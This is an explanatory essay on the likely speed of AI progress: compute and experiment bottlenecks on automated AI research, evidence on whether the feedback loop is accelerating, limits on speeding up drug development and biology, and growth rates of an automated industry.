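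The disagreement particularly affects one of Forethought's workarounds, using better algorithms to run more experiments on the same chips. Better algorithms allow more experiments of a fixed size, but they also raise the standard of the latest models. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, both rise by the same proportion, so the number of full-size experiments stays the same. Whether this version is right depends on how reliably small experiments predict the results of large ones, and on whether that reliability improves.

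If the elasticity is below 1, the supply of chips would limit research effort however large the automated workforce became. Whitfill and Wu show that progress could then accelerate forever only if each discovery made the next so much easier to find that even a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion. They consider this fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to support a firm conclusion either way. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed the same over the decade, but if it changed, it could distort both results, especially the second. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive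 and propose an experiment in which a laboratory would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### The length of a training run

Even for a company with enough compute, training the most powerful models takes months. If each generation can design only a somewhat better successor, the length of a training run limits how fast AI can improve itself.

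Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how the length of a development cycle limits the speed of self-improvement. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections, that compares the extra research productivity from a small improvement in AI with the added difficulty of going further. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. In his basic model, more money and staff speed up progress without changing this number, and they cannot make an improvement multiply by it more than once per cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, an initial advantage can double at most every six months, whatever the research budget. Doublings within days, as in the later stages of an intelligence explosion, would need development cycles that last days.

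Forethought thinks that training cycles would shrink. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of ten to train a larger model and the remaining factor of three to finish in a third of the time. The length of a training run is a commercial compromise, and a company whose models go out of date within weeks would choose shorter runs. It could also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, although the methods that avoid long training runs might prove weak.

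### Is the loop already accelerating?

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the loop was strong enough in 2026 to accelerate without growth in compute or human staff. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Based on past data, making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the index. To keep the loop going, those 6.5 points must make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

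The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026 Anthropic's own staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

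They also think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same range. To reach 15% per point, Anthropic's researchers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

But the 15% threshold is uncertain, because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times a year. If research inputs still tripled annually, the higher figure would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. However, research inputs may have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. The test supports the view that no runaway acceleration had begun, but it gives little reason for confidence about the following year.

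Almost all the direct evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of its comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for the models it released in 2025. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

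None of these self-reported figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Lines of code are an especially poor guide, since they rose far more than releases did on GitHub. OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows how much more the company is willing to spend on AI coders, but the initial share could have been tiny. The comparison of research decisions comes closest to measuring judgement, where AI has been weak. Anthropic has also divided its research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one. But Tadepalli notes that it publishes only overall shares, so outsiders cannot use the ratings to test a model of the feedback loop.

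One company's figures could also miss part of the loop, because laboratories copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and use the same tools. Suppose that, in Burtsev's model, each of three laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains 0.2 from each of its two rivals. None could sustain an acceleration alone, but the three together have a reproduction number of 1.1.

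### Short bursts and narrow gains

An acceleration could begin and then stop. In one model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI can improve only one part of the training process, so the other part soon limits progress, as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI is likely to help most with work that a computer can check quickly, such as making existing models cheaper to run, and least with work that takes a full training run to check.

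The same pattern could make AI much better at AI research without making it much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve itself, from broad ones, which affect the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. AI might then produce remarkable results in mathematics, software and computational chemistry while improving only slowly at messier work. The gains could still spread, for instance if an AI trying to improve a benchmark score discovered how to learn new tasks from very few examples.

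Tadepalli distinguishes two other conditions that must both hold for a self-sustaining acceleration. AI must take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough, and the compute needed to run it must fall quickly enough. People become the bottleneck if AI takes over their tasks too slowly. If its compute needs fall too slowly, a fixed supply of compute has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks. If research work has the same distribution of task lengths as METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The automation condition looks easy to meet, since the estimated return is 3.45 and only 1 is needed. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold, with a return of 1.07 and a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000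 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on the ranges he chose. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws.

In his model, people always do some of the tasks, so it describes the period before human-level AI better than the period after. Once AI can do all the research, only the efficiency condition would remain, and it held in 56% of the draws. But the model omits the compute that experiments need. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, including that compute could reverse the result.

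### When the economy joins in

The supply of compute would soon grow. Revenue from AI would pay for more chips, and AI that can do research could design better ones. According to Forethought, between 2006 and 2022 each doubling of cumulative research spending on AI chips halved the price of computing about five times. That return is higher than any of Forethought's estimates for software, although Forethought warns that the figure may be somewhat too high.

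*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback. Progress in each area of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation with all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors automated, the equations reach a singularity, a point of infinite growth, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough.

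The result shows that a return to software slightly below 1 could be enough if better chips and higher revenue make up the difference. But money has an effect only after the chips, buildings and power supply are built, so this part of the feedback is slower than the software part.

### How fast can compute grow?

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) separate the growth of AI's resources into three parts. The computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together these give a factor of about 11 a year, which they round down to ten. The first two parts, which cover hardware, account for a factor of nearly four. Cunningham and colleagues collect similar figures. The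 world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Growth in spending is the least likely of these trends to last. An industry that spends 1% of the world's output on hardware, and multiplies that spending by 2.5 each year, would need nearly all of the world's output after five years. Either the world economy starts growing much faster or growth in hardware spending slows. If spending stopped growing, the compute that companies could buy each year would still rise, but only by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

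Electricity creates a similar problem. If the total computing capacity of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, and chips do 1.5 times as much computing per watt each year, demand for electricity would still grow 2.2-fold a year, or about fiftyfold in five years. At that rate, a company whose data centres use one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need about fifty gigawatts five years later.

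Some physical parts of this expansion take much longer than others. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, broke ground on its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Data centres can be built much faster. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months, and ran gas turbines on the site because the grid could not yet supply enough power. Getting power from the grid often takes longer than constructing the data centre. American power projects that started operating in 2023 had typically first requested a grid connection nearly five years earlier. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory. Three manufacturers make almost all of it, in plants as complex as the ones that make the chips.

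AI could shorten some of these delays, for example by designing plants or finding spare power on the grid. But a company that wants more chips within a year has to get them mostly from existing plants, because it cannot build a new chip plant that quickly. In the short run it can build data centres, generate its own electricity and take chips away from other uses.

### What happens when compute falls behind

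Burtsev adds a hardware limit to his model. He defines physical headroom as the compute that exists when software first reaches human level, divided by the compute that a human-level system needs. He assumes, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human level) needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and that the supply of compute grows by about 25% a year.

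In his example, software alone would take about 12 years to get from human level to superintelligence. With a headroom of 8, hardware keeps up and causes no delay. With a headroom of 2, the supply of compute still has to grow fiftyfold, which takes nearly 16 years, so the transition takes about four years longer. With a headroom of 0.75, there is too little compute even for human-level AI, and both milestones come later.

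Compute supply has recently grown much faster than 25% a year. At 3.3-fold growth a year, a fiftyfold increase takes only 3.3 years, so hardware would no longer slow a 12-year transition from human level to superintelligence. It would still slow Burtsev's most rapid scenario, in which software makes the transition in under six months. With a headroom of 2 and the recent growth in chips, that transition would take more than three years. A compute shortage therefore matters most in the scenarios where software improves fastest. Better algorithms could reduce the hundredfold requirement, but the size of the reduction depends on how much software progress relies on scale.

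### How long could software stay ahead?

Comparing the software loop with the recent growth in chips gives a rough answer. Suppose again that full automation shortens the first doubling of software to one month. With a return of 0.5, software improves 13-fold in the first year, while the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold. Software progress then slows, and after about three years chips have grown by the same factor as software. With a return of 0.7, chips take about six and a half years to catch up. With a return of 1 or more, they don't catch up until software approaches its own limits.

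The lead is shorter if experiments are a strict bottleneck. At an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited researchers only double research output, which would cut software's doubling time from six months to three. If research output then stays at that level and the return is 1, the next two doublings take six months and a year. After 21 months, software has improved eightfold, but the chips have also grown eightfold.

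Software could plausibly improve faster than hardware for two to several years after AI takes over AI research, with most of the advantage coming early. The longer estimate holds only if small experiments remain a good guide to large models, and the evidence on that is mixed. Even two years would leave AI well above human level on existing chips. After that, progress would depend increasingly on how fast people and machines can build chip plants and power stations.

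## How far can AI speed up biology and medicine?

Biology is a good test of how much abundant intelligence can speed up work that depends on slow experiments. Biologists have to wait for cells to divide, animals to fall ill and patients to recover, while software researchers can often test an idea within hours.

Amodei, who worked as a biologist before he moved to AI, predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". The AI he has in mind would work as a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, tells people or robots how to run them, and invents new methods, as well as analysing data.

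### Amodei's argument

Amodei thinks that a tiny number of discoveries, roughly one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of the rest of biology and medicine follows from them. Many of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.

He claims that many more talented researchers could make ten times as many such discoveries a year. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists first saw CRISPR sequences in bacterial DNA in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, to edit genes in general. Successful projects also often began as cheap afterthoughts, so money does not seem to have been the main limit.

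Finally, many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could pursue hundreds of them at once.

This argument is weak because it starts from successes. For every neglected idea that turned out like CRISPR, there may have been hundreds that looked just as promising and failed, and only experiments could have shown which would work. Better tools, including those for reading and editing genes, have not made medicines cheaper to develop. According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Amodei's tenfold increase may be right for discoveries but too high for treatments.

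### Why a century would not fit into one year

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. Both would mean progress at least 100 times as fast as today, but the longer period leaves time for more experiments to be done one after another.

Suppose a round of animal experiments takes four months, and nobody can plan the next round before seeing the results. A treatment that needs eight rounds then takes at least two years and eight months. A thousand laboratories could develop a thousand such treatments in parallel, but each would still take at least that long.

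AI could reduce the number of rounds of experiments needed by choosing more informative ones. Amodei thinks some minimum would remain, because nobody can work out everything about living organisms by logic alone.

### How long a new drug takes

Drug development has the best records of how long biological work takes and how often it fails. After laboratory and animal studies, a candidate drug goes through three phases of human trials, and then a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results.

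| Stage | Typical duration | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I: safety and dose, in a few people | 2.3 years | 47.3% |
| Phase II: first real test of whether it works | 3.6 years | 28.0% |
| Phase III: large confirmatory trials | 3.3 years | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91.8% |
| Whole path | 10.5 years | 6.7% |

The durations cover 2011 to 2020 and come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The success rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which analysed 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023. At these rates, about 15 drugs enter human trials for each one that reaches the market.

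Estimates of the median time for the whole clinical development path vary with the sample. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) reports 8.3 years, based on FDA review documents. The data company IQVIA puts the median at 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Trials did not get faster in the first years of widespread AI use. Patient enrolment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025.

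Part of the decade is idle time between trials, when companies analyse results, decide whether to continue and plan the next study. These gaps totalled 17 months per programme in IQVIA's 2025 report, according to the trade publication Drug Store News. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that they had grown by three months, which brings the total to about 20 months.

### What instant thinking would save

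These figures give a rough lower limit on how long it would take to develop a drug if all design and analysis were instantaneous. Suppose that the laboratory work before the first human trial now takes four years, so that the whole programme takes 14.5 years. Suppose also that half of the laboratory work is design and analysis, although this share varies a great deal between drugs. Instant design and analysis would save two years in the laboratory and, at best, all 20 months of gaps between trials, which would leave 10.8 years. If the regulator's review also took no time, the programme would take 9.5 years, which is only about 1.5 times as fast as today.

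A lower failure rate can reduce the total time by sparing researchers from having to start again, but it does not shorten the path of a drug that succeeds. The next table assumes that each failure comes at the end of Phase II and that researchers must learn from it before they can design the next candidate.

| Failures before the drug that works | Total today | Total with instant design and analysis |
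|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 years | 10.8 years |
| One | 24.4 years | 17.0 years |
| Two | 34.3 years | 23.2 years |

For a disease that would otherwise take three attempts, finding a drug that works on the first attempt saves about 20 years. Making the thinking instant while the number of failures stays the same saves 11 years. AI may therefore help a slow programme most by predicting which drugs will work.

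Companies can also test many candidates at once. If each has a 6.7% chance and they fail independently, about 33 candidates give a 90% chance of at least one approval. Doubling the success rate halves that number to about 16, but the first approval still comes after 10.5 years of trials and review. In this case, better prediction saves money and reduces the number of patients needed for trials more than it saves time. Candidates that rely on the same mistaken theory of a disease would tend to fail together, so testing more of them would help less than the calculation suggests.

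### Drugs that work well need smaller trials

Amodei replies that trials are slow mostly because today's drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need large studies to tell whether it does more good than harm.

More effective drugs can be tested in smaller trials. To compare a drug with a placebo, a trial typically needs about 16/*d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a drug four times as effective needs 25. Hospitals can recruit 50 patients much faster than 800, and if drugs were this effective, ten times as many could be tested without running out of volunteers.

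Some drugs already get through clinical trials quickly. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* examined drugs for rare diseases that the FDA approved between 2020 and 2023. The median time from the first human trial to the application for approval was 7.2 years, but the lung cancer drug adagrasib took only 2.9 years. Adagrasib received accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before it can show that patients live longer.

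Even a drug that works very well may need a long or large trial. If it is meant to prevent heart attacks over ten years, researchers must either follow patients long enough to count heart attacks or find an earlier sign that predicts them. Detecting rare side effects requires many patients.

### What the Covid-19 vaccines sped up

The Covid-19 vaccines show how quickly a vaccine can be developed when money is plentiful and regulators readily give permission. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. The first volunteer received a dose in mid-March. Phase III trials began in late July, and the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use in mid-December, nine months after the first dose.

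Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took almost no time to design, though the design drew on years of earlier research into messenger RNA and related coronaviruses. The gaps between trials nearly disappeared because Moderna planned each phase while the previous one was still running. It enrolled 30,000 people in about three months. Governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and the final review took under three weeks.

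The biological steps took as long as before. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, which together took about three months. The trial also had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus, and this happened faster because the epidemic was severe. If 1% of the 15,000 volunteers on placebo fall ill each month, researchers see 150 cases in a month. At a tenth of that infection rate, collecting the same evidence takes ten months.

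Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months. To do that, they would have had to accept less safety data and a different kind of evidence that the vaccines worked, such as antibody levels instead of infections, or results from deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. Urgency can remove most of the delay caused by organisations, but the remaining delay depends on what evidence society will accept.

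### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

AI-designed drugs have done well in early trials, but they have not yet shown a clear advantage in Phase II, where most drugs fail. The economics publication ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules in clinical trials. Between 80% and 90% passed Phase I, compared with about half of drugs historically. About 40% passed Phase II, which is typical.

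A 2026 review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, offers a plausible explanation. Phase I mainly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and how the body absorbs it. Phase II tests whether acting on a particular target in the body will treat the disease. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules but not yet better at choosing targets.

The sample is too small to settle the question. If a 40% success rate came from ten drugs, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from 12% to 74%, a range that includes both a serious decline and a dramatic improvement in success rates.

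Newer data show a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I, far more than in the comparison group, but they did only about as well as the others in Phase II. Most of the AI-enabled programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target.

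A high pass rate in Phase I can also mean the test is easy. Chancellor found that more than 75% of all drugs passed Phase I from 2006 to 2008, but fewer than 40% do now, partly because companies look for signs of effectiveness earlier and drop weak candidates sooner. If the AI companies were simply letting weak drugs through, more of their drugs should have failed in Phase II, but Roland reports no such increase.

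With a 75% pass rate in Phase I and Chancellor's averages for the later stages, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. About nine drugs would then enter trials for each approval, compared with 15 today. This would be a substantial saving, but a successful programme would take just as long.

The most advanced example is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the drug's biological target and the molecule itself. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the group on the highest dose and fell by about 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The groups were small and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Rentosertib has since moved towards Phase III. *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), published by IntuitionLabs, which sells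 AI services to the industry, states that the FDA had fully approved no AI-discovered drug by October 2026. In one serious failure, the software company Schrödinger stopped developing its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after the drug was linked to two deaths.

These drugs came from systems far weaker than human-level AI, so their results are poor evidence of what a virtual biologist could do. The results do show that it would have to understand disease better than today's tools do.

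### A disputed discovery in 21 hours

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that about 950 AI agents searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes in roughly 21 hours. The agents picked out 3,500 and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. CRISPR has a similar pattern, so the system might be useful for editing genes.

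Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. But 950 agents working for 21 hours is about 20,000 hours of work, or ten years full-time for one person. The agents finished quickly because there were so many of them, not because each was faster than a scientist. Even so, Amodei's forecast relies on this kind of parallel work.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared key results with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes his concern that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude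 on user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It acknowledged that others had already identified the enzyme but claimed credit for recognising the pattern beside it.

Mestre says his group had analysed the same data that Claude found, from a 2022 experiment. Nobody has publicly shown that his work influenced the result. If it did not, the case supports Amodei's view that existing data contain important discoveries that a larger number of capable researchers could find. If it did, the case is much weaker evidence of how fast AI can make discoveries by itself.

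The remaining work will take longer than the search did. Anthropic has not determined what the system does or shown that it can edit genes, and its report has not been peer reviewed. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but preliminary. Finding out what the system does will take laboratory experiments, and turning it into a treatment would take trials.

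### What robots can speed up

Automated laboratories could shorten some of that work. Anthropic has opened a biology laboratory near San Francisco to study whether AI can run laboratory robots with little human help, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. AI already handles some of the paperwork and planning. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, one of the company's models scored 0.83 on a test of understanding laboratory protocols, compared with 0.79 for people. Anthropic also said that the drugmaker Novo Nordisk had cut the time for writing up clinical studies from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, though ten weeks is about 2% of a ten-year programme.

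A robot that runs around the clock works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. It can prepare more samples, start the next experiment overnight and repeat a procedure exactly, but it cannot make cells grow faster. Robots help most where people cause the delay, for example when an experiment takes an hour but nobody reads the result for two days.

### Does every test have a fixed cost?

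Critics of very fast forecasts argue that intelligence can help researchers choose better hypotheses but cannot avoid the time it takes to test them. Luuk (2026), who works at the drug company Pfizer, turns this argument into a model in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*.

A researcher in the model chooses the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of all hypotheses is productive, the chance of choosing a productive one is

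β + (1 − β)*r*

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 has a 19% chance of picking a productive one, while a superintelligent researcher with a β of 0.9 has a 91% chance. The superintelligent researcher therefore needs about a fifth as many tests. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage rises toward a limit of ninefold (0.9/0.1).

Luuk then simulated a search in which discoveries make further discoveries possible. A perfect researcher, who always chose the best hypothesis, needed 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit and 902 when each took 100. In both cases the researcher had to wait about as long as nine tests take, and intelligence could not remove that wait.

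The ninefold ceiling depends on how often ordinary researchers are assumed to pick the best hypothesis. If they do so only 0.9% of the time, the ceiling rises to 100-fold, and in the simulations the advantage over such a researcher reached 55-fold. The model also assumes the length of a test, so it cannot rule out that someone will find a shorter one. Luuk mainly argues against the idea that AI could master new physical technologies within weeks, which Amodei also rejects. Nine unavoidable tests of a year each would still fit into a decade.

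### Replacing the slow tests

The best reply to Luuk is that researchers can change which tests they need. Amodei expects AI to develop better animal and cell models, or even simulations, that predict what will happen in people. One candidate is the organoid, a cluster of human cells that grows into something like a miniature organ. Another is the organ-on-a-chip, which keeps human cells alive in tiny channels that imitate blood flow. Researchers have begun to combine these chips with computer models of the patient.

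Drug development has plenty of room for improvement. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents. It found evidence of subsequent human trials for the same or a related condition for only 20% of the studies. Of 83 drugs with a known outcome, regulators had approved just three as new drugs for the condition studied in the animals.

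Suppose a new laboratory model could identify half of the drugs that would fail in Phase II, without rejecting any that would succeed. Of 100 drugs that would have entered Phase II, 64 would remain and 28 of them would pass, so the Phase II success rate would rise from 28% to 44%. If the model identified nine in ten failures, the rate would be about 80%. Even then, because drugs also fail at other stages, only about one in five that enter Phase I would reach the market on Chancellor's averages for those stages, compared with one in 15 today. But each failure identified in the laboratory would save a slow programme almost six years of Phase I and Phase II trials.

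Researchers would have to show that such a model works, which could bring back the delay they hoped to avoid. For many diseases, they can check it against drugs whose effects in people are already known, including those that failed in decades of trials, and this could take weeks. But for a disease that no drug has ever slowed, they have no success to compare with, and the first test of the model would be a full-length trial.

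Regulators have started to accommodate these methods. A 2022 US law removed the requirement to test drugs on animals before human trials. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. Later that year it introduced vouchers for selected drugs, promising a review within one or two months. In early 2026 its leaders said that one large confirmatory trial, supported by other evidence, would normally be enough, where the agency had often asked for two. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so this change will save more money than time. Even with these reforms, researchers must follow patients for as long as a treatment takes to show its effects.

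### Would the treatments arrive within ten years?

Whether Amodei's forecast holds depends partly on what counts as progress. Biologists could plausibly gain decades' worth of knowledge and tools within ten years, especially where experiments take days and many can run at once. Approved treatments are harder to speed up. At today's trial speeds, a drug that AI designs on the first day would take 10.8 years to reach approval, even if thinking took no time and nothing failed.

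Amodei's scenario requires much faster clinical trials. He imagines about one year from start to finish for a drug, with a few tries for each disease. Three tries would take about three years, so a discovery made as late as the seventh year could still reach patients by the tenth.

Adagrasib, which spent 2.9 years in trials, suggests an intermediate case. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports a recent median FDA review time of 9.9 months. With that review time and two years of laboratory work, the total is 5.7 years. A drug on that schedule would have to start within about four years of the arrival of powerful AI to meet the ten-year limit. Most of the discoveries that AI made in the second half of the decade would reach patients after the decade ended.

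The forecast is most credible for conditions where a treatment shows its effect within weeks, such as infections and some cancers, and least credible for ageing. Amodei includes a doubling of the human lifespan among the possibilities, but he concedes that it might be impossible to confirm within the period. A treatment that let people live to 150 could exist by the tenth year, but proving that it worked would take decades more.

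## How fast could a fully automated industry enlarge itself?

Unlike medical research, which has to wait for living bodies to respond, industry mostly has to wait for other industry. Existing mills, workshops and power stations can supply the steel, machinery and electricity for a new factory, but not the workers it also needs.

A bakery with ten ovens and ten bakers gains little from another ten ovens unless it can hire more bakers. The same is true of a whole country. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most of their investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could make robots that did the work of people, industry could put its output into more machines and more robots to run them, and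 growth would compound without any new invention. Economists usually expect advanced countries to need new ideas to keep growing, but Binder argues that this holds only while workers can't be manufactured.

Robots already make robots on a small scale. According to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), robots at a plant near Mount Fuji have assembled other robots for the Japanese company FANUC around the clock since 2001. But assembly is only the last step. A fully automated industry would also have to produce the motors, steel, chips and electricity.

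The maximum growth rate of a fully automated economy is the fastest rate at which it could grow if it reinvested all its output. This is also called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it.

### Two quick estimates

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, starts from a simple ratio. In 2022, American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital, such as buildings and machines, and produced $2.6 trillion of value added, which is the value of its output minus the materials and services it bought. If all that value took the form of new capital, manufacturing could produce as much capital as it already has in 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years. (Forethought prints both figures in billions, which must be a slip, and its summary table has the fraction upside down. Neither affects the result.)

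Strictly speaking, this is a payback time. If new capital were put to use immediately, it would add to output before the 2.1 years were over, and the stock would double in about 1.4 years (0.69 × 2.1), ignoring wear.

Some corrections lengthen this estimate and others shorten it. Complex factories often take more than a year to build. Human labour makes up about half the cost of producing capital goods, and the robots that replace it would also cost money. But an automated factory can run day and night, which Forethought expects to outweigh the cost of the robots. Better management by AI might cut the time by another factor of two to four. Forethought's final estimate is roughly a year or less.

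Its second estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and matches the best workers, who are perhaps twice as productive as average, would earn $240,000 a year. If the robot's price is $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Five months is too short, because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If manufacturers spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production, but the robots have to double in one year, that part of the cost rises tenfold. Manufacturers would also have to build new factories in weeks, which would be very expensive if it were possible at all. These problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of two years, so Forethought raises its estimate to one to two years. It then accounts for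 AI taking over design and management, which may make up half of a robot's cost, and again arrives at about a year. Both estimates rely on factors of two that nobody has measured, so their agreement is weak evidence. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

### Two industries worked by hand

A more careful estimate has to account for what each industry needs from the others, and two industries are enough to show the method. Suppose a steel mill and a machine works use the same kind of machine, and labour is free. In the mill, one machine makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. In the machine works, one machine turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

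If the mill and the works each start with 100 machines, the mill makes 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the works to build 100 machines. Twenty of these replace worn-out machines, and the other 80 enlarge the stock of 200. The stock therefore grows at a rate of 0.4 a year and doubles in 0.69/0.4, or 1.7 years.

The growth rate depends heavily on how machines are divided between industries. With 150 machines in the mill and 50 in the works, two-thirds of the steel goes unused, and the works builds only 50 machines a year. After replacements, the total number of machines grows at a rate of 0.15 a year and doubles in 4.6 years.

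The same answer comes from two equations. Let *s* be the tonnes of steel and *m* the number of machines made each year, and let *g* be the growth rate. The works uses all the steel, and the new machines have to cover both growth and wear:

*s* = 10*m*

*m* = (*g* + 0.1) × (*s*/10 + *m*)

Putting the first equation into the second gives *m* = (*g* + 0.1) × 2*m*, so *g* = 0.4.

If both plants ran twice as many hours, each machine would make twice as much, and *g* would rise to 0.9. Growth would more than double because wear would stay at a tenth a year. If the longer hours also made machines wear out twice as fast, *g* would be 0.8.

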